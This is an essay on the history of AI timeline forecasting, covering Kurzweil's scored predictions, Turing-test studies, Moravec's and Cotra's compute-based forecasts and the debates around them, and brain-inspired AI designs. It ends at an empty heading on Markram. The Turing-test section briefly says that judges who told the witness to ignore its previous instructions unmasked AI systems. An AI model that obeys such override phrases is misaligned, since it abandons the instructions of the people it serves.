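The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, which fits the record of the field's founders. All six gave waits shorter than the overall median, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. Otherwise, people writing before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, so the expected date moved later as time passed. The median predicted date was 1988 among seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000, and 2051 among sixteen who made them later. Both groups are small, and some of the later researchers were probably responding to the failure of earlier predictions.

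### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Most of the dates in the database have not yet passed, so it is more useful for studying what people predicted than for judging who was right. Ray Kurzweil made enough shorter-term predictions to have a track record. He had worked on speech recognition, text recognition and electronic trading, and in 1999 he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most of the near-term predictions are about how people would use computers, and few are about human-level AI.

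Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in random order and judged at least ten. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously chosen 2009 as a round ten years ahead. The 531 judgements came out as follows:

| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
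| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Could not be classified | 11% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |

One volunteer judged all 172 statements and made almost a third of all the judgments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group of volunteers, on another website, was harsher and judged 57% of the statements false or weakly false. The second exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

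Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more highly. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 predictions for 2009. According to *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories add up to 86%, which *Futurist predictions* notes is often repeated by others as his accuracy rate. Armstrong and colleagues' volunteers gave him 42% on the same basis. Even if every statement they found weakly false or impossible to classify had counted in his favour, he would have reached only 68%.

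Part of the gap comes from how the scorers divided up the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer explains in the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil* that he marked the first statement false and the second true. If they were counted as a single prediction, it would be a failure. Splitting can also lower a score, because one wrong prediction about computers may make several that depend on it wrong too.

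The scorers also disagreed about what words meant. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He defended this partly by counting each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer, which few other people would do. His forecast of continued economic expansion was harder to defend, because the world economy shrank in 2009. The New Atlantis highlighted that forecast from a *Forbes* review that found most of his predictions for 2009 wrong.

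Whether 42% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody had asked other forecasters in 1999 to judge the same statements. Some that the volunteers marked true seem easy now, such as that China would be a powerful economic player, but that may be hindsight, since China's growth could have stalled as Japan's had. Armstrong and colleagues thought the predictions were often quite specific and called the result impressive. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested to them that he did not learn well from his mistakes. They advised readers to trust his extrapolations of computing trends more than his personal judgement.

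Kurzweil's self-assessment may not be unusually generous for a futurist. The futurist who wrote *More on technological forecasting accuracy* also reviewed their own forecasts from the 1990s and rated 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. The total of 88% is slightly higher than Kurzweil's score for himself.

### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong organised a larger scoring of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers, most of whom went through all 105 statements, made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%. Kurzweil's success rate was 24% for these twenty-year predictions, down from 42% for his ten-year ones.

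Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include convincing three-dimensional images, and people to have a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. He also wrongly expected chips made of carbon nanotubes. He did better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation, though some of it became good only shortly before the deadline. Two of his failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would happen remotely, arguably came true for a while in 2020, but because of the pandemic.

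Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is right about what will happen but too early, which can be tested by checking his predictions for 2019 again later. If he is ten years early, most of them should be true by 2029. If technology moves half as fast as he expected in 1999, the right year to check is 2039. But many of the predictions will stay true once they come true, so his score should rise over time even if neither theory is correct.

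### A Turing test by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000, machines would fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.

Machines now do much better than that. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 games in which a judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang. Without that persona the figure was 36%, still above Turing's threshold. The judges also took ELIZA, a simple chatbot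 from the 1960s, for the human in 23% of its games, so some of them were easy to fool.

In a longer, fifteen-minute version, judges still picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The lower figure does not prove that the extra time helped, because the model was different too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from 36 games in Finnish, a language its researchers expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

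Kurzweil's bet on his forecast has much stricter conditions. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The Daily Dot puts the stake at $20,000. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. At least two judges must conclude that the computer is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

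The published tests are too short to settle the bet, and most of their judges didn't try very hard. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen studied. The most accurate judges were the few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Judges chosen for a famous bet would know these tricks and have two hours to use them.

On Metaculus, 525 forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet. On a separate Metaculus question about a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030. The two results are consistent only if forecasters think the bet's version is easier, or if different people answered the two questions.

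Unlike Good, Kurzweil has not moved his date. When he made the bet, 2029 was 27 years away, and Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that his 2024 book still gives it as the year when computers reach human intelligence. In the rules of the bet, he treats passing the test as demonstrating human-level intelligence. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. If Bergen is right, Kurzweil could win the bet in 2029 and still be wrong about human-level AI.

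## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

After most researchers had stopped naming dates for human-level AI, a few people kept calculating them from the growth of computing power. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend in computer speeds to find the year when computers would match it. This method appeals to people who distrust expert intuition, because engineers can at least measure computer speeds. But the best-known early forecast of this kind was too early, and the most careful recent one now looks too late to many people who follow the subject.

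### Moravec's forecast for 2010

Hans Moravec used the method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina because researchers understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that the whole brain does about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds, predicted that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time.

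The forecast looked safe because computer speeds were growing exponentially. If the brain turned out to do a hundred times more computing than Moravec thought, computers would catch up only about seven years later. Supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations a second by 2008, but in 2010 nobody had anything close to human-level AI.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the failure through an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. A forecaster has to know all three to predict the date. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks we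 know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of knowledge requires.

He illustrates this with a joke law, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't say when the Earth would be destroyed, because we don't know what the minimum IQ is now. Moravec was in a similar position. He had estimated how much computing a brain does, but he needed to know how much computing the programmers of 2010 would need, with the methods they had. (Whether a machine needs as much computing as a brain at all is a separate question.)

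### Cotra's estimate of training computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report for Open Philanthropy usually called "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the quantity that Moravec had left out. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition rests on effects rather than abilities, although the blogger Scott Alexander thought in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his summary of the report, that such AI would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

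Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on many examples and adjusting the parameters as they go, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. Researchers measure this computing in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. By 2022 a supercomputer in Japan was fast enough to run a network of the size Cotra had in mind, but a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have taken it about 300,000 years.

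Cotra first estimated the computing needed to run the network. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one fires about once a second. At roughly one operation per firing, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had put the plausible range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which places Moravec's figure at the bottom. Cotra then raised the estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁶, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

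The next step was to work out the training. Judging by existing networks, one that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and a network with more parameters needs more training examples, almost in proportion. The computation for training is then:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of running) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

The middle term, which Cotra calls the horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of experience a network needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. If the only way to learn to run a company is to run one and see whether it succeeds, each example might take years. With Cotra's central values, training takes very roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon, so a task with feedback after a year takes about a million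 times as much computation to learn as one with feedback after half a minute.

There were arguments for both long and short horizons. Evolution selected people partly for their ability to learn new skills over months and years, and a network might need equally long examples to acquire that ability. But human trainers can reward a promising step without waiting for the final result. Long tasks can often be broken into short ones, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. Cotra therefore used three ranges of horizon length, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

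She added three estimates that don't depend on a brain-sized network in the same way. Each of the six is an "anchor", weighted by how likely she thought it was to be the best guide to the minimum computation needed with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about a thousand times the computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
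| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
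| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's summary, the last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. In that case, Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in 32 years, or a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because machines learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading. This gave 10²⁷ FLOP, which rose to 10²⁸ after she ruled out or gave less weight to amounts that companies could easily have afforded. She doubted this anchor because AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used 10²³ FLOP at a cost of about $1 million.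 If a little more than that were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared by 10²¹ animals alive at any one time and 10⁴ FLOP a second for each animal. The last figure is a guess for a nematode, a tiny worm, which she took as typical of our ancestors over the whole period. She expected researchers to do better than evolution, which was under no pressure to limit the computation it used. She said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

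The genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far less than a brain-sized network. Evolution produced large brains by searching through compact genomes, so perhaps researchers could search for something similarly compact. Cotra doubted that they could design such a search soon. She found the genome's size more plausible as a rough guide to how much of a network's training would need long horizons.

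### From computation to a date

Cotra's weights implied a roughly even chance that training would take less than about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so that much computation would have cost about $300 quadrillion. She expected three trends to close the gap between that cost and what developers were spending.

The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance every two to three years. Developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025 and double that every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of a large country's GDP. The combined effect of more computation and better algorithms is called growth in effective compute.

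In a simplified calculation, the price of computing halves ten times between 2020 and 2045. If algorithmic progress is equally fast, the computation needed also halves ten times. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about a million, from $300 quadrillion to $300 billion, which is within the spending limit for 2045. Cotra's full model is more conservative, because each trend eventually slows. It also combines the whole range of estimates, and gives a 10% chance that someone can afford the training by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

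This is strictly a forecast of affordable computation, since developers might lack data or might find a method that needs less computation. Cotra thought such complications roughly cancelled out. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her overall estimate in 2020 was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved the median to about 2040.

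Alexander tested the model in 2022 by changing several inputs at once. He rearranged the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth of its original value, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did little. But faster algorithmic progress pulled the date forward while the spending, growth and price changes pushed it back, so testing them together hid how much the result depended on each one.

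### The dispute of 2021 and 2022

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. We know that brains and chips use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is useless. He thought comparing their computing power was no better justified, and seemed sensible only because we don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will.

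Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines were just coming within range of the brain's power use while starting to manage things animals do well, such as recognising objects. He thought computation met these conditions, and he knew of no better measure. Developers have since kept getting better systems by using more computation, which supports his argument but doesn't show that human-level AI takes the particular amount Cotra calculated.

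Karnofsky also said that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the model. Cotra argued that once developers could afford to train one enormous network with 2020 methods, they would do either that or something cheaper, so the calculation gives a rough upper limit on the date rather than a prediction of the method they would use. The limit holds only if the expensive method would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that a network of the GPT type would improve little beyond a point not far past GPT-3, however large it was.

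They also disagreed about algorithmic progress. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, algorithms became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky argued that someone with fifty times as much computing power should then be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 using only the methods of 2006, which he considered absurd. He thought progress came from new approaches that use computation differently, which a smooth trend could not capture.

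Alexander reports several replies. Mark Xu suggested that more computing power improves each method only up to a point, and that new methods matter mainly because they can use more of it. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computing power had grown far more than the number of researchers, and that better hardware also helps people find better methods. On this view, researchers tend to find a suitable method soon after the computing power for it becomes available, so a forecast based on computing power is less naive than it looks.

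Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, used chess to measure progress in hardware and algorithms. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing than the actual winner used. Modern hardware would have made the same win more than a thousand times cheaper, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But software seems to matter far more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms could hardly reach that level with any amount of computing. The measured speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the difficulty of the task used to measure it, and Cotra had relied on an easy one.

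Yudkowsky went further and said that Cotra's date was too late. He argued that either deep learning, the current approach based on large neural networks, would succeed quickly, or people would find something better long before the 2050s. One objection is that a new approach might need more computing power, just as deep learning needed far more than Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky answered that methods would tend to become less like evolution's blind trial and error and more like a child's efficient learning. He also thought it suspicious that the report, like so many others, had put AI about thirty years away.

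The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism that turned out to matter more. He argued that the model, despite its detail, amounts mostly to an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper, and that its result depends on one or two inputs. He added briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. Cotra had acknowledged that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

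Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and also expected faster algorithmic progress. He criticised Cotra's model as too confident because it treated the rates of improvement in prices and algorithms as single fixed numbers. Cotra had spread her uncertainty about the computation needed over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but had allowed for much less uncertainty about how quickly developers would reach that amount.

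### The underestimated growth rate

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviewed the forecast again six years after Cotra made it. It used John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became in a year. The expected figure for raw computation is implied by the other two.

| Quantity | Expected yearly growth | Measured yearly growth |
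|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast of raw computation was fairly good. Cotra predicted the rise in spending and the fall in prices quite closely, at a time when a billion-dollar training run sounded far-fetched, but she did not allow for developers training models for longer. About three quarters of the forecast's total shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic progress.

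Cotra had taken her main evidence on algorithms from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks from different years until each was as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had worked directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

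Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reach it with less computation. The most advanced systems had much more room for improvement. Cotra's adjustment caused only the smaller part of the error, because even without it, halving the required computation every 16 months means efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, far below the measured threefold.

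### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

The model Crox checked comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Davidson kept Cotra's idea that AI improves continuously with more training computation and better algorithms, and added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so the remaining tasks are automated sooner. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

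With updated inputs, Crox's version gives about 2030. The corrected growth rates account for only about half of the change, although Alexander credits the result to them. Crox started from a version of the model in which AI can do practically all economic work by about 2040, and faster growth brought this forward only to late 2034. He also lowered the effective compute required by almost four orders of magnitude, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That judgement is much harder to check than a growth rate. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, even though he assumed in most of them that growth would slow.

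A simple example shows why the growth rate matters so much. Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run fell short of what was needed by twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. This is close to Cotra's middle estimate, since GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed to close the gap is:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

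With 3.6-fold growth, this is 21.6 years, which gives a date of about 2042. With 10.7-fold growth, it is 11.7 years, or about 2032. This simplified example ignores uncertainty and any help from AI in research. It also keeps growth constant, whereas Cotra expected growth to slow after the mid-2020s, which is one reason her own median was 2052 and not 2042.

By the same formula, if training needs a thousand times more computation than expected, AI arrives 5.4 years later at the slower growth rate and 2.9 years later at the faster one. A thousandfold error about the brain therefore shifts the forecast less than the error about growth did. But Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a difference of 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster. The choice of anchor could matter less than growth only because Cotra put most of the weight near the middle of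 that range.

### How much credit the model deserves

Alexander defends Cotra's approach while accepting that her date was probably about twenty years too late. AI did improve through larger and larger training runs, as she expected. The strange anchors at the two extremes made little difference, because the central one gives nearly the same date by itself. He argues that she would have made a startlingly good forecast in 2020 if she had corrected only the rate of algorithmic progress.

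This defence depends on a date that has not arrived. AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so nobody knows how much computation that takes. Alexander says that 2030 matches current opinion, but opinion is divided and could be wrong. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected the chance of AGI to reach 50% only after 2050, though by a different definition. It is also easier to find the input that needed correcting once the answer seems known.

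David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how efficiently the algorithms of 2020 used computation compared with the brain, and she drew on comparisons between technology and nature, such as those between dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

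The objection is serious because the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. Someone using the same comparisons to estimate the computation needed with the algorithms of 2000 would have got about the same number, and then subtracted twenty more years of progress. Those twenty years reduce the requirement by a factor of about 200 at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion at the measured threefold rate. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes the choice of starting year matter much more. Cotra had some evidence tied to 2020, such as her comparison of AlphaStar with a honeybee, whose brain does about as much computing, but that evidence was very rough.

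Alexander also uses newer evidence to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor. AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and by early 2026 they could do some that take hours, without yet being transformative. However, the length of task a system can complete differs from the length of experience it needs for each training example. Cotra had listed several ways short training examples might produce long-term skills. If anything, the success of systems trained largely to predict the next word supports short horizons.

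Progress may also have been less smooth than the defence suggests. Around 2024, developers found that AI systems solved much harder problems if they could compute for longer before answering, though this makes every answer more expensive. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count as the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky predicted, but Cotra's model leaves out this source of improvement because it counts only the computation used in training.

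If current expectations are roughly correct, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. His reasons have held up less well. No replacement for deep learning has appeared, and systems descended from GPT-3 went much further than he suspected they would. But he had argued that AI would come before the 2050s through either deep learning or something better, so only one of the two had to work. He gave no probability distribution, so his forecast can't be scored against Cotra's.

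Cotra's distribution gave AI a less than 10% chance of arriving by the date that Alexander now takes as the median. A wider range of growth rates would have raised that figure. Uncertainty about the inputs meant that AI might come much sooner than Cotra calculated, but some critics in 2020 dismissed the exercise as too uncertain and went on assuming that AI was far away.

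## Does copying the brain help to build AI?

Moravec and Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would take. Others have treated the brain as a design to copy, and at least one set a date. In biomimetic design, engineers build a machine by copying how a living thing does the job.

AI designers copy the brain to different degrees. Some borrow a principle, such as learning by strengthening and weakening connections, and ignore almost everything else. Others copy an architecture, giving a program parts that correspond to parts of a brain and interact in similar ways. The most ambitious try to simulate a brain neuron by neuron, in the hope that intelligence will result even if nobody understands how. Borrowed principles have been useful several times. Copied architectures have a weaker record, and nobody has come close to simulating a human brain accurately.

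### What the Wrights learned from birds

The inventors of the aeroplane watched birds and seem to have learned something from them, although critics of brain-copying often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

Three and a half years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright described his plans to an experienced American glider designer in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1900). He had noticed that when a gust tips a buzzard over, the bird twists the tip of one wing up and the other down to roll level again. He meant to build a glider with wings that twisted the same way. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot who died after a crash in 1896, had kept his balance by swinging his body to shift his weight, but watching birds convinced Wright that they used a more forceful method.

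Copying a bird could also mean copying its flaws. Some designers set the wings in a shallow V so that the aircraft would right itself, and buzzards hold their wings the same way. Wright's notes, *Observations on Soaring* (1900), record that buzzards had more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold their wings level, and that the V helped only in still air. The brothers' account, *The Early History of the Airplane*, describes the V as automatic in theory but flawed in practice.

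The Wrights also abandoned flapping, the most obvious feature of bird flight. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, but the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers, which have no counterpart in birds, for thrust. According to *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress history, they lost faith in Lilienthal's wing data after two seasons of gliding, spent months on propeller calculations and then built their own engine. Wilbur had told Chanute that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than to equal nature's machinery.

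The brothers' accounts differ on how much the birds contributed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Orville, years later, could think of nothing original they had learned from birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, because you see the trick only once you know what to look for. *The Wrights* traces the idea of twisting the wings to a cardboard box that Wilbur twisted absent-mindedly. The 1900 letter is better evidence than a late recollection. It shows that Wilbur took the buzzards seriously before he built a full-size glider, but it can't show whether the birds gave him the idea of twisting the wings or only confirmed it.

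Both Wright brothers thought that learning to fly took practice as well as observation. In a lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur said that you can learn to ride a difficult horse by getting on it or by studying it from a fence, and that most good riders learn by getting on. He had calculated that Lilienthal spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

### Principles borrowed from the brain

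The artificial neuron is the clearest case of borrowing in AI. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting how much each input counted. Today's networks still use the same basic step:

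output = f(weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + constant)

Here f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The formula leaves out the timing of a real neuron's pulses, its branching shape and nearly all of its chemistry. Statisticians were using weighted sums long before 1943, so engineers might have found something similar without looking at brains. But the idea of connecting many such units and letting them learn came from people thinking about brains.

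Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, were inspired by more specific findings in biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Other cells respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area, as if they combined signals from several cells of the first type. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of these two types, so that later layers could recognise larger shapes wherever they appeared. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits in 1989.

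LeCun's network also applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it had to learn what an edge looks like only once. A brain can't easily do this, because each patch of cortex has its own physical connections and must learn or inherit them separately. The designers kept the principle that Hubel and Wiesel had found and improved on it with a technique convenient for a computer.

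In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and here the ideas have travelled in both directions. Richard Sutton, who developed the field with Andrew Barto, drew on psychologists' experiments with animals. In 1988 he published a method that learns from the difference between what the program expected and what happened next. In simplified form:

prediction error = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

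Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets some juice. At first the juice is a surprise, so the error is positive when it arrives. Once the monkey has learned the connection, the positive error occurs when the light comes on. The juice then produces no error, and if it fails to arrive, the error is negative. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fired more when the error should have been positive and less when it should have been negative. In the 1990s Peter Dayan, Read Montague and others recognised that the pattern matched the equation. The algorithm came first and helped to explain the neurons, though people sometimes cite dopamine as a source of reinforcement learning.

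Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, has little to do with biology. It measures the error in a network's output, then works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed. The program then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons don't seem to send the precise backward signals this requires. Researchers have since found looser versions that a brain might be able to carry out, so the brain may do something comparable. But nobody came up with backpropagation by examining a brain, although several of the people who popularized it in 1986 were psychologists who wanted to explain the mind.

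Google researchers working on translation designed the transformer, which underlies nearly all large language models, in 2017. It calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to every other word and combines their information accordingly. The researchers called this "attention", but they wanted a network that could process a whole passage at once during training, because that uses modern chips efficiently. People, by contrast, read one word after another and can't remember thousands of earlier words exactly.

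Current language models combine artificial neurons and reinforcement learning, which came from the study of brains and behaviour, with backpropagation and the transformer, which came mostly from mathematics and engineering.

### Copying the architecture

Spiking networks are closer to biology than ordinary neural networks. An artificial neuron usually passes on a number, while a spiking neuron sends brief pulses and encodes information in their timing or frequency. In the most common version, input builds up in the neuron like a charge that slowly leaks away. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets to zero. The main attraction is energy efficiency, since a silent neuron can use almost no energy on a chip designed for spiking networks.

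Spiking neural networks, which send pulses as neurons do, are hard to train. A pulse is all or nothing, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, but backpropagation needs the output to change gradually. Researchers get round this by treating the pulse as a smooth curve during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it afterwards. Both approaches still rely on backpropagation, which is less brain-like than the spiking networks themselves. Claimed energy savings may come from the chip or an easier task, unless the spiking and ordinary networks do the same task equally well and the comparison includes the energy used to move data in and out of memory.

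A brain-inspired reasoning model got a much better test. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network from the Singapore company Sapient. HRM has one module for slow planning and another for fast, detailed work, modelled on the brain's processing at several speeds. It has only 27 million parameters, yet it reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The paper presented this as progress towards general-purpose reasoning, and online discussions of it drew millions of views.

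ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of HRM mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the model was good for its size. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, though only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then replaced the two brain-like modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may account for part of that gap.

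Most of the gain came from a loop that the paper had said little about. HRM makes a draft answer, feeds it back in and revises it, up to a set number of times. A single revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. HRM also benefited from training on the worked examples from the puzzles it would face, though not on their answers. It still reached 31% when ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from its training. The testers concluded that HRM was mostly learning a separate solution for each puzzle.

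Later work also suggests that HRM's split into two modules isn't essential. The researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the modules with a single, even smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored higher on ARC-AGI-1. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats HRM as a single module that runs repeatedly, because earlier tests had shown that the split wasn't essential. It raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9% by combining several changes.

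HRM's loop does resemble the brain, which is full of connections that feed signals back. But ARC Prize points out that the loop also resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design from mainstream AI research. Feedback is such a general idea that we can learn little from the loop's success about whether copying the brain helps. The hierarchy that HRM is named for, which was its special feature, contributed least.

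### Markram's ten-year forecast

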